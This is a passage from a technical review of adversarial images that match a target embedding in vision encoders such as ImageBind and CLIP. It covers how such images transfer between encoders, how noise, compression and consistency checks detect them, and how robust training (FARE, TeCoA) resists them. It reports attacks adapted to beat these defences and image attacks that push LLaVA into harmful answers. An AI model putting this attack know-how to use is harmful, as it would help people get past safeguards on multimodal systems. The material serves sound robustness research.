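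Salman and colleagues deny that their procedure is mainly an adversarial attack. In their January 2024 paper, they call it "fundamentally different" from traditional attacks and "classifier agnostic", because it uses no classifier-specific features. They argue that images with matched embeddings will appear the same to any downstream model that builds on the embedding. They repeat the claim for text targets in *Unaligning Everything*.

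Matching an embedding is meant to reveal which images an encoder treats as equivalent. A classifier attack can't reveal this, because it can succeed while the image's embedding remains far from the target's. Matching the embedding also has consequences for other heads, as the proof and the image-generation results show.

The best direct comparison of the two kinds of altered image comes from earlier work on ordinary classifiers. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) distinguished "label adversaries", made to change the label a network assigns, from "feature adversaries", made to imitate another image's internal representation, in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. Most of their experiments used the convolutional classifier CaffeNet and its layer FC7, which outputs 4,096 numbers and comes just before the class scores.

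When each pixel could change by at most ten brightness levels, the altered image's average distance from the target was 12% of the original distance. In 71 of 100 pairs, the altered image and the target had the same three nearest neighbours among training images. The network gave the altered image the target's label in 95 of 100 pairs, although the loss contained no label.

Sabour and colleagues then compared these feature adversaries with label adversaries. Many units in such a network output zero for any given image, so they measured how far the sets of active units overlapped, dividing the number active for both the original and the altered image by the number active for at least one. At FC7, the overlap was 39% for label adversaries and 12% for feature adversaries. At the fifth convolutional layer, it was 70% and 33%. Label adversaries thus keep much more of the original image's activation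 pattern. Their representations were also unusual compared with those of nearby natural images, whereas the representations of feature adversaries were typical of those near the target.

They also tested Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for label adversaries, which is that networks are too linear. They replaced CaffeNet with its linear approximation at the start image and searched for a match using that approximation. The resulting images never got closer than about 80% of the original distance, far worse than the ordinary search at FC7. This suggests that linearity doesn't explain these matches, at least in CaffeNet. Salman and colleagues found ImageBind roughly linear along the paths they tested, so the role of linearity may depend on the network.

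A failure in the 2016 study also supports the distinction. After fine-tuning CaffeNet to recognise photographic styles, the researchers could still easily produce adversarial images by using the class scores in the loss, but matching the FC7 representation often failed. They suspect that fine-tuning had distorted it, so that distance at FC7 was no longer a useful loss.

These results support Salman and colleagues' distinction but not a claim that the method is new. Sabour and colleagues had matched representations eight years before *Unaligning Everything*, which describes existing attacks as built around a classifier and not its representation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* classes Sabour and colleagues' method as a modified version of an earlier classifier attack. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) generalised the idea by using a Euclidean loss to move an image's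 representation, at any layer, towards any chosen vector. *Unaligning Everything* (2024) applies essentially the same loss and optimisation to vision transformers with a shared image-text space.

An embedding match is "classifier agnostic" only for heads that take the matched embedding as input, which excludes LLaVA if the match is in the pooled vector. Even for those heads, identical outputs are guaranteed only when the embeddings are equal; if any difference remains, some head can separate the images. In both papers, Salman and colleagues checked their ImageBind matches with ImageBind's own zero-shot classifier, so they didn't test the claim across independently trained heads.

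The third limit is that the proof doesn't cover a classifier that processes the pixels with a different network, because it isn't a head on the attacked encoder. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, tested this with six contrastive encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and four versions of CLIP trained to resist small pixel changes. Their loss combined matching with a classifier attack by rewarding similarity to the target text and penalising similarity to the original class. The penalty was larger while the attacked model still gave the original label.

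Each attack's score was the increase it caused in a separately trained ResNet-50 classifier's output for the target label, minus the average change for randomly chosen labels. An equal blend of the original photograph and a real photograph of the target class scored about 5.4, which served as the reference. With changes of up to four brightness levels, the average score was between 0.08 and 0.39 for all six encoders. Even at 64 levels, no average reached the reference, although the robust encoders came much closer than ordinary CLIP.

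For ordinary CLIP, larger gains in similarity to the target in the attacked encoder didn't come with larger gains in the ResNet's evidence for the target. In a separate comparison, a 100-step attack raised similarity in the attacked encoder to as much as 0.63, compared with 0.49 for the standard 20-step search, but the ResNet's evidence for the target was no higher. Yang and Zhou therefore warn against treating similarity in the attacked encoder as proof that an image contains the target concept.

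## Does an image that matches in one encoder match in another?

An image that matches in one encoder usually doesn't match in another unless the two are closely related. A second encoder $f'$ receives the pixels, unlike a head on the first encoder $f$, which receives only $f(x)$. Pixel changes that don't affect $f(x)$ may therefore have a large effect on $f'(x)$. An exact match in $f$ guarantees an exact match in $f'$ only if $f(x)$ determines $f'(x)$, which would make $f'$ a head on $f$.

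The three-pixel encoder $A(x)=(x_1,\,2x_2)$ doesn't depend on the third pixel. Take a second encoder, $B(x)=(x_3,\,2x_2)$, which doesn't depend on the first, and let the target image be (0.6, 0.4, 0.9). The search in A ends at the same image as before:

| Image | Embedding in A | Embedding in B |
|---|---|---|
| start (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.0) | (0.5, 1.0) |
| match in A (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.8) |
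| target (0.6, 0.4, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.8) |

The distance to the target falls to zero in A, but only from 0.45 to 0.40 in B. The small drop in B comes from the second pixel, which affects both encoders. The search also follows the sensitive directions of $f$ when $f$ is a real encoder. The match carries over only if the pixel change also moves the image's embedding in $f'$ far enough towards the target's.

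### Closeness and task success

Transfer is the extent to which an image optimised on one encoder, the source, has the intended effect on another. For a target image $y$, we can measure it as the rise from $\cos(f'(x_0),f'(y))$ to $\cos(f'(x),f'(y))$, where $f'$ is the second encoder, $x_0$ is the start image and $x$ is the altered one. For a target text, we replace $f'(y)$ with the text's embedding from the second model's text encoder.

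Comparing $f'(x)$ with the original target vector would be meaningless, because each encoder has its own coordinates. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, illustrate this with two networks that compute the same output from differently rotated internal representations. Any pixel change has the same effect on both outputs, but a change added directly to the internal representation does not. With a random rotation in 1,024 dimensions, the best such change for one network has on average about 2.5% as large an effect on the other, and half the time the effect has the wrong sign. By the same reasoning, a pixel match would transfer perfectly between two encoders whose embeddings differ only by a rotation, but separately trained encoders need not be related in this way.

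The other common measure is success on a task, such as how often the second model's zero-shot classifier chooses the target label. Task success can be high even when closeness is low. In the toy example, a head on B that outputs yes when the second coordinate is below 0.9 gives the same answer for the match and the target, although they are far apart in B.

Many studies report only untargeted success, an even weaker test, because the embedding in the second model doesn't have to approach any chosen vector.

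### What the OpenCLIP results show

Zhang and colleagues optimised images on one encoder, allowing changes of up to 16 brightness levels, and tested them with zero-shot classifiers that used other encoders. The table gives the percentage of images that received the target label.

| Source | ImageBind | OpenCLIP ViT | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
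| OpenCLIP ViT | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| both OpenCLIP models | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The paper highlights the success rates in the last row, 100% on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP. ImageBind's image encoder is a frozen OpenCLIP ViT-H. If the OpenCLIP transformer in this experiment was that same model, the two image encoders are identical and the 100% involves no transfer. AudioCLIP started from a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, and images made on the OpenCLIP ResNet-50 alone already succeeded in 88% of cases. The joint search did produce single images that work in both families, but it used a model closely related to each tested encoder.

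The AudioCLIP figures also come from a partly trained checkpoint. The images didn't transfer to the checkpoint from the end of AudioCLIP's training.

Amazon's proprietary Titan embedding is a better test because Zhang and colleagues didn't know how it was built. Only 3% of the images made on open encoders transferred directly. A hybrid method that started from those images and continued the search using Titan's own outputs succeeded 42% of the time. The same kind of search without those starting images succeeded 30% of the time. With 50 test images, that is 21 successes against 15, so chance could explain much of the difference. The 3% isn't a whole number out of 50, so it was probably calculated from a different number of images. The hybrid images had an average cosine similarity of 0.42 with their target texts, compared with 0.47 for genuine pairs, so they weren't especially close matches.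 Zhang and colleagues suggest that Titan may be partly based on CLIP, or that the method may work beyond related encoders, but the results don't settle which.

### Tests across encoder families

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result in *SPOOK*. They started from a white image, tried random changes to single colour values, and kept those that raised the cosine similarity with a target. The results look like blank images with a few coloured dots. For OpenCLIP, the targets were the names of 1,000 ImageNet classes. DINOv3 has no text encoder in this experiment, so its targets were the average embeddings of photographs from each class. An image counted as a success if its target ranked first among the 1,000, which would happen by chance 0.1% of the time.

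| Source | Second encoder | First in the source | First in the second | Top five in the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | 93.9% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.5% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 93.9% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

The images almost completely failed to transfer, even between two OpenCLIP models with different patch sizes. But they are an extreme case, because they contain only a few hundred altered values, each chosen for its effect on one encoder, and nothing from a photograph. Altered photographs might transfer somewhat better.

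In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) tested an untargeted attack on 18 vision transformers trained without captions. The attack altered photographs to move their embeddings away from the originals. It rarely transferred from one model to another, and there was no clear pattern to when it did. Transfer was more likely between models of different sizes trained by the same method, but was inconsistent even there.

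Results for visible patches are more mixed. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested patches for infrared images on four CLIP-family encoders. Patches optimised on OpenAI's ViT-L/14 succeeded against that model 94% to 100% of the time, while patches made on MetaCLIP had average success rates of only 13% to 28% across the tested models. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports higher average transfer rates, 0.82 and 0.83, between three driving models in two scenarios. The highest rate, 0.92, was between two models with CLIP encoders, and transfer involving the model with an EVA-CLIP encoder was somewhat lower. A patch can disrupt several models without matching a target embedding in any of them, so matches may still transfer poorly despite these high rates.

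Transfer also seems to depend more on the image encoder than on the language model behind it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) swapped the vision encoder in LLaVA while keeping the same language model, and found limited transfer between groups of encoders. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) found that ALIGN, another image-text model, kept some of its accuracy on images altered to fool CLIP.

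Freiberger and colleagues made new master prints for BLIP and for SigLIP. Their experiment shows that the weakness recurs across encoders, but it does not show that a single image can exploit it in all of them.

### Optimising against several encoders

A search can look for an image that matches in several encoders at once by minimizing the sum of their losses. Such an image can exist, as with a single encoder, because it has more pixel values than there are outputs to match. Sixty-four encoders with 1,024 outputs each have 65,536 outputs in total, while the image has 150,528 pixel values. To first order, at least 84,992 independent directions of pixel change leave every output unchanged. A joint match within a strict limit on pixel changes may still not exist, especially if the encoders require conflicting changes.

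A simple model shows why the result should also work better on an encoder outside the search. Suppose each encoder's pixel gradient is the sum of a common part of length 1 and an individual part of length 3, with all these parts at right angles to one another. Averaging over $K$ encoders keeps the common part and shrinks the individual part to $3/\sqrt K$. The cosine between the average gradient and that of a new encoder is then

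$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+9/K}\,\sqrt{10}}$$

This is 0.10 for one encoder, 0.25 for 16, 0.28 for 32 and 0.30 for 64. It cannot exceed 0.32, because the new encoder's individual part stays unknown. If the encoders have no common part, averaging doesn't help.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, found a similar pattern of diminishing returns. They optimised one set of pixel changes, each of up to 12 brightness levels, that lowers the similarity between any image's original and altered embeddings. They added these changes to images from eight datasets and tested nine CLIP-type encoders that they hadn't used in the search. The success rate is the percentage of zero-shot accuracy that the changes removed.

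| Encoders available to the search | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% |

At each step, the search used only some of the encoders, preferring those that the pattern had fooled least. Picking encoders at random from the pool of 16 still gave 66.9%, so most of the improvement over a single encoder came from the variety of the pool. The effect on language models that accept images varied. On COCO photographs, going from one encoder to the pool of 64 raised the loss in caption quality from 9% to 30% for LLaVA and from 19% to 64% for BLIP-2. On one question-answering dataset, MiniGPT-4 was no more affected than with a single encoder.

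These are untargeted results, so they don't show that matches transfer equally well. The tested encoders also weren't fully independent of those used in the search. For example, the largest search pool included a ViT-H/14 trained on MetaCLIP data, and one of the nine tested encoders was a larger MetaCLIP model.

### Shared features or shared training

One explanation of transfer is that different networks learn the same predictive features. If a faint texture helps to recognise dogs in photographs, many encoders will learn to use it, and adding it to a picture of a church will affect them all. The other is that encoders with the same training data or architecture develop the same quirks, including ones that don't help to recognise anything. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes an early finding that similar architectures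 lead to similar adversarial changes. The two explanations overlap, because networks trained on the same pictures can also learn the same useful features.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Pixel changes optimised on some of them worked nearly as well on the others, so transfer doesn't require identical weights. Both explanations predict this result. The experiment also allowed pixel changes of at least a quarter of the full range, if pixels run from 0 to 1, which is large enough to form a visible pattern.

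Shared training data and a broadly similar architecture aren't enough for attacks to transfer. Nearly all the models that Pulfer and colleagues tested were vision transformers trained on ImageNet, yet attacks rarely transferred between them. Attacks can also fail to transfer from a model to a fine-tuned version of it. Images made on the original DINOv2 model reduced its classification accuracy to 0.2%. On the same images, accuracy was 10.4% after light fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additions to the network, and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning may also be why images made on a related ResNet transferred poorly to the finished AudioCLIP.

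Other results suggest that very different models share some features. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), ImageNet classifiers improved an attack on CLIP's ViT-L/14, although they were trained differently from CLIP. This is weaker evidence than direct transfer because the attack also used CLIP's outputs to guide its search.

The strongest support for shared features comes from the robust encoders in Yang and Zhou's study, the four versions of CLIP trained to resist small pixel changes. They have the same ViT-B/32 architecture as the study's ordinary CLIP. These are the results at a limit of 64 brightness levels, for which the reference score from the ResNet-50 is about 5.4:

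| Attacked encoder | Cosine with the target text | ResNet-50 evidence for the target | Target in ResNet-50's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.66 | 2.0% |
| SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.3% |
| FARE (robust) | 0.38 | 3.29 | 18.0% |
| TRADES (robust) | 0.32 | 4.30 | 21.3% |
| PMG (robust) | 0.32 | 4.90 | 26.3% |
| TeCoA (robust) | 0.32 | 4.98 | 26.7% |

Images found with ordinary CLIP had the highest cosine similarity to the target but little effect on the ResNet. Architecture can't explain the gap between ordinary CLIP and the robust versions, FARE and TeCoA. The gap may arise because robust training removes sensitivity to features peculiar to one encoder, which leaves the search with features that other networks also use. For FARE and TeCoA, but not ordinary CLIP, images that gained more similarity to the target also tended to gain more evidence from the ResNet, with rank correlations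 between 0.24 and 0.51.

Yang and Zhou didn't test this mechanism, and they used existing models that may differ in more than robustness. A cleaner experiment would train two architectures on each of two separate image collections with the same objective, then compare transfer between all four encoders. If shared features are the main cause of transfer, images should still transfer between encoders trained on different collections, provided that both collections contain similar kinds of pictures. None of these studies varied data and architecture separately in this way.

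## Can such matches be detected or prevented?

An image found this way seldom matches the target in another encoder, and small random changes to its pixels often break the match even in the encoder used for the search. Detection methods exploit this fragility. Prevention means retraining the encoder so that small pixel changes no longer move an image's embedding far.

### Adding noise

In a February 2024 paper, Salman and colleagues added Gaussian noise to images, which shifts every pixel value by a separate random amount. They made 100 noisy copies of one photograph from each of Imagenette's ten classes, and ImageBind labelled every copy correctly up to a noise standard deviation of 0.3. Images with matched embeddings were far more sensitive to noise. When the researchers altered parachute photographs to match the embedding of a tench, the noisy copies kept the label "tench" at a standard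 deviation of 0.02, but most reverted to "parachute" at 0.03.

To detect modified images, the software labels an image, adds noise, and labels it again. If the two labels differ, it reports the image as modified. The brightness levels in this table assume pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Standard deviation of the noise | In brightness levels | Images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 50% |
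| 0.03 | 8 | 64% |
| 0.04 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.15 | 38 | 100% |
| 0.30 | 77 | 100% |
| 0.70 | 179 | 81% |
| 0.90 | 230 | 50% |

Both 50% results are no better than guessing if half the images were modified. The test passes every image at a noise level of 0.02 because the noise changes hardly any labels, and it flags every image at 0.9 because the noise changes nearly all of them.

Salman and colleagues explain the effect of noise with a linear approximation. Let $t_a$ and $t_b$ be the text embeddings of two labels, and let $m=f(x)\cdot(t_a-t_b)$ be the lead of label $a$. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ then gives the lead a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|J^{\top}(t_a-t_b)\|$, so label $b$ overtakes label $a$ with probability

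$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-m}{\sigma\,\|J^{\top}(t_a-t_b)\|}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This accounts for labels changing more often as the noise grows. It can't account for the parachutes, because the probability never exceeds one half. "Tench" should still have beaten "parachute" in at least half of the noisy copies, and it lost in most of them. The encoder must therefore curve noticeably near the altered image, in a way that makes noise pull the embedding back towards the original. The researchers suggest that the changed singular values of the Jacobian play a part, but they leave the mechanism open.

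The test compares labels, so it would miss a parachute photograph that matches the embedding of another parachute photograph. Imagenette's classes are very different from one another. With closely related labels, such as breeds of dog, noise would probably change the labels of more unmodified photographs.

Salman and colleagues propose the same test for text targets in *Unaligning Everything*. Neither paper describes an attacker who knew about the test, so the 100% figure applies to images that were not designed to pass it.

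### Compression and consistency checks

Zhang and colleagues tested countermeasures against an attacker who knew about them. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and altered images often depend on that detail. Compressing each image before encoding it cut the attack's success in zero-shot classification from 100% to 5% for ImageBind and 27% for AudioCLIP. When the researchers adapted the attack to the compression, success rose to 88% for ImageBind and 94% for AudioCLIP. All these attacks allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels and ran for only 200 steps.

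| Altered image | Compressed first | ImageBind: success | ImageBind: cosine with target | AudioCLIP: success | AudioCLIP: cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | no | 100% | 0.77 | 100% | 0.50 |
| ordinary | yes | 5% | 0.17 | 27% | 0.07 |
| adapted | no | 72% | 0.36 | 98% | 0.23 |
| adapted | yes | 88% | 0.40 | 94% | 0.21 |

The adapted images recovered most of the success rate but only about half of the cosine similarity. That similarity is enough for a zero-shot classifier, but an image generator needs a closer match, so compression may still give generator heads some protection.

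A consistency check compares an image's embedding with the embeddings of slightly changed copies. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet photographs, using six changes, including blurring, mirroring and compression. In ImageBind, the average cosine between an image and its copies was 0.88 for unmodified photographs and 0.37 for ordinary altered images, which are therefore easy to pick out. For the adapted images it was 0.78. The researchers conclude that the attack defeats this check too, because the values overlap with those of unmodified photographs.

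The two groups overlap only partly. With compressed copies alone, unmodified photographs averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and adapted images averaged 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.08. If both groups follow normal distributions, a threshold of 0.83 would flag about 89% of the adapted images and 11% of the unmodified ones. But if only one image in a thousand is adapted, more than 99% of the flagged images would be unmodified. These images were also adapted only to compression, and an attacker could adapt images to pass the consistency check as well.

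### Training an encoder to resist small changes

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), which turns an existing CLIP encoder into a robust one. Let $f_0$ be the original encoder, which stays fixed, and $f$ the copy that training changes. For each training image $x$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|f(z)-f_0(x)\|^2$$

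The condition under the maximum lets each pixel value change by at most $\varepsilon$. Each training iteration uses ten steps of projected gradient descent to search for the permitted image $z$ whose embedding is farthest from the original one, then updates the encoder's weights to reduce that distance. The unmodified image is also a permitted $z$, so a low loss keeps its embedding close to the original too, and heads built for the original encoder can still work without retraining.

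A low enough loss would rule out matches near $x$. Suppose that no permitted change moves the embedding farther than $\eta$ from $f_0(x)$. By the triangle inequality, every permitted image $z$ then satisfies

$$\|f(z)-t\|\ \ge\ \|f_0(x)-t\|-\eta$$

for any target $t$. If the embeddings have length 1, the target is at right angles to the original and $\eta$ is 0.5, the distance to the target stays above 0.91 and the cosine below 0.59. FARE doesn't prove such a limit for any image. Its inner search finds the worst case only approximately, and only on training images.

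An older method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) by Mao and colleagues, uses text to supervise training. It has the same inner search over nearby images but a different loss, $-\log p_y(z)$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the zero-shot classifier assigns to the correct ImageNet label. The correct label has to score higher than the other 999, but the embedding can otherwise move freely.

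Schlarmann and colleagues identify two harmful effects. The encoder can become distorted for categories outside ImageNet, since their texts never appear in the loss. The embedding's length can also change arbitrarily, because the loss depends only on cosines. This matters for language models such as LLaVA, which use embeddings without normalising them. FARE avoids both effects by using the original embedding as its reference, and it needs no labels.

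### Accuracy with and without an attack

Schlarmann and colleagues trained both kinds of encoder from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with two passes over ImageNet, which took about 0.2% as much computation as the original training. The number after each name in the table is the maximum change to each pixel during training, in brightness levels. Accuracy under attack is the percentage of images that keep their correct label when an attacker may change each pixel by up to the stated amount.

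| Encoder | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, 2 levels | ImageNet, 4 levels | 13 other datasets, no attack | 13 others, 2 levels | 13 others, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
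| FARE, 4 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA did better than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. On the other datasets, FARE's accuracy without an attack was about seven percentage points higher. The difference was largest for identifying car models, where the original encoder scored 77.9%, FARE trained at four levels scored 63.8%, and the corresponding TeCoA encoder scored 37.9%. Both methods did badly on satellite photographs, where the original encoder scored 62.6% and FARE scored 18.3%.

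These figures come from attacks on a classifier, but they also give a minimum estimate of how many images are safe from being changed to match the embedding of a picture from another class. An image with such a match would normally get that picture's label, so if no permitted change can produce a wrong label, none can produce the match. This estimate assumes that the attack finds a wrong label whenever one exists. The true share of safe images could be much higher, since reaching a chosen embedding is harder than crossing the nearest class boundary.

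Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output one of six exact sentences, starting from 25 photographs for each and changing pixels by up to four levels. The attack worked in all 150 cases with the original encoder, in three with the FARE encoder trained against changes of up to two levels, and in none with the one trained against changes of up to four. FARE's training loss uses only one summary vector per image, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors, so the protection extended beyond the vector used in training.

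In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues trained robust versions of other encoders, including DINO, which has no text encoder. They tested how often these encoders agreed with people about which of two pictures looks more like a third, where guessing gives 50%.

| Encoder | No attack | Changes of up to 4 levels |
|---|---|---|
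| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| the same with FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% |
| the same with TeCoA | 91.0% | 79.1% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 1.1% |
| the same with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% |

Robust training usually lowers classification accuracy, but it made the encoders match human judgments better, even on unattacked images. One possible reason is that people also ignore faint pixel changes when they compare pictures.

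Croce and colleagues also used a robust CLIP encoder to detect unsafe images by comparing images with stored examples. When an attacker could change pixels by up to eight levels, twice the limit in training, the encoder was 75% accurate, while competing encoders fell below 40%.

Yang and Zhou still included FARE and TeCoA in their 2026 transfer tests. Their results also bear on how much such training hinders text matching, a question Salman and colleagues left open in *Unaligning Everything*. The training made matching harder, but at a limit of 64 levels the attack still brought images about as close to the false text as an ordinary photograph is to its correct caption in CLIP.

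### Images beyond the bound

FARE's loss doesn't constrain images that differ from $x$ by more than $\varepsilon$. A robust encoder should prevent changes of four levels from giving the church photograph the embedding of the boy with the tench, but a very different image could still have that embedding. Robust training doesn't change the sizes of the image and the embedding, so the null space stays large and exact collisions must still exist. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and moved its embedding in a robust encoder towards that of a chosen photograph, although the result looked like a picture instead of noise.

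Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, explain the difference with a linear model. Its sensitivity depends on its largest singular value, while its null space determines which inputs it can't distinguish. In the toy encoder $(x_1,\,2x_2)$, replacing the 2 with a 1 halves the largest singular value, but the third pixel still doesn't affect the embedding, so exactly the same images share an embedding as before.

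Protection can extend somewhat past the training limit, but it weakens. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to try to make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful requests. With a FARE encoder trained at a limit of 4 levels, LLaVA gave 13 harmful answers without an attack, 16 when the attack was limited to 32 levels, and 23 at 64. With the original encoder, it gave 12, 28 and 36. They warn that a better attack might do more damage.

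### Too sensitive or too invariant

Making an encoder ignore larger and larger changes eventually makes it match images that people see as different. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that a classifier with the same output for every image is perfectly robust but useless. Similarly, if an encoder gave every image the same embedding, no pixel change could move the embedding, but every image would match every other. They also describe a less extreme case, a digit classifier that first turns each pixel black or white. Small changes rarely affect it, but pictures that people read as a 1 and a 4 can become identical after this step.

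In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had already shown that large changes to an image can leave an ordinary classifier's output the same. They built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards because it outputs as many numbers as it receives. Only 1,000 of the outputs are class scores. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining outputs from another, then ran the classifier backwards to compute the matching image. It looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. The classifier was about as accurate as VGG19, a standard network. A gradient search produced the same failure in a ResNet-152. The paper attributes the failure to the training loss, which doesn't require the class scores to depend on everything in a picture that distinguishes the classes.

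*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows why no single pixel limit avoids both problems. Every image has a smallest change that makes people give it another label, but some larger changes leave the label the same. In the paper's goldfinch example, a change of Euclidean length 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves it recognisable. A model that resists only changes below the smallest label-changing size may still react to harmless larger ones, but a model that resists all changes up to a limit above that size must ignore some that do change the label, such as the swap to a pineapple.

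The conflict would disappear if the distance measure always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then use it to classify every image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

### What a certificate can guarantee

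A certified defence relies on a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the output, rather than on tests against known attacks. Tramèr and colleagues studied a handwritten-digit classifier that had such a proof for 87% of test images, with a limit of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They changed digits within that limit until many looked like other digits. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images made by an automated method and 12% of those the researchers made by hand. The proof was still correct, because it covers only whether the output stays the same, not whether the change has turned the digit into a different one.

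That limit corresponds to 102 brightness levels, whereas the robust CLIP encoders use two or four. Changes that small rarely alter what people see in photographs, so the small bound limits the present encoders more than this trade-off does. The trade-off appears at larger bounds. In a 224 by 224 pixel image with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by four levels produces a Euclidean length of 6.1, and changing every value by 16 levels produces 24.3. A proof that covers all changes up to length 24.3 would also cover the pineapple, at a distance of 19, if the goldfinch picture has the same size and scale.

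Zhang and colleagues apply the argument to embeddings. They show that a change larger than 0.3 per pixel can leave a picture looking similar, while one smaller than 0.3 can make it look different, and conclude that no limit is right for every image. A limit can still be useful, because a proof at four levels would exclude many matches with invisible changes.

Croce and colleagues knew of no shared image-text embedding with a certificate. They describe one for image similarity, LipSim, which learned from an ensemble of encoders and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, with a considerable loss of accuracy. For unit-length embeddings, a constant of 1 alone would not rule out matches, because changing every pixel value by one level moves the image farther than the distance between two embeddings at right angles. To guarantee that changes of up to four levels in each pixel value move the embedding by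 at most 0.5, the constant would have to be about 0.08.

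## Why does the search return noise, and what makes it return a recognisable picture?

The images that match a photograph's embedding include the photograph itself, altered pictures of different scenes, and images that look like noise. The matching loss doesn't favour natural pictures, because a noise image and a natural one have the same loss if both have a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target. The image the search returns depends on the start image, the numbers the search adjusts, and any other terms in the loss.

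### Feature inversion and the first image priors

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, ran such searches about six years before CLIP. They took a photograph's representation at one layer of an ImageNet classifier, started from random noise, and looked for an image with the same representation. In the notation used so far, their loss was

$$\frac{\|f(x)-t\|^2}{\|t\|^2}+\lambda R(x)$$

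The first term is the matching loss. The second is an image prior, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Their main prior, total variation, adds up the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x)=\sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

Noise gets a large penalty because neighbouring pixels differ everywhere. The exponent $\beta$ determines how the search treats edges. For $\beta=1$, a rise in brightness from 0 to 1 along a row adds 1 to the penalty, whether it happens in one jump or in ten steps of 0.1. For $\beta=2$, the jump still adds 1, but the ten steps add only 0.1 in total. Mahendran and Vedaldi found isolated spikes in their results with $\beta=1$. Setting $\beta=2$ removed the spikes but washed out the edges. A further term kept pixel values within a normal range.

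They tested three strengths of the prior on 100 ImageNet photographs. The error in the table is the remaining distance to the target representation, as a percentage of the average distance between two of the photographs.

| Strength of the prior | Error at the first layer | Error at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 20.2% | 5.9% |
| 50 | 40.8% | 8.5% |

At the first layer, the strongest prior quadrupled the error. At the last layer, it raised the error by only about three percentage points and made the pictures easier to recognise. With a much weaker prior, the inversions were still very accurate but barely resembled natural images. So both recognisable and unnatural-looking images can match closely at the last layer, and a search needs to give up only a little accuracy to find the recognisable ones. The recognisable matches also differed from the original. Inversions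 of a flamingo photograph contained several copies of the bird, or parts of it, at different positions and sizes.

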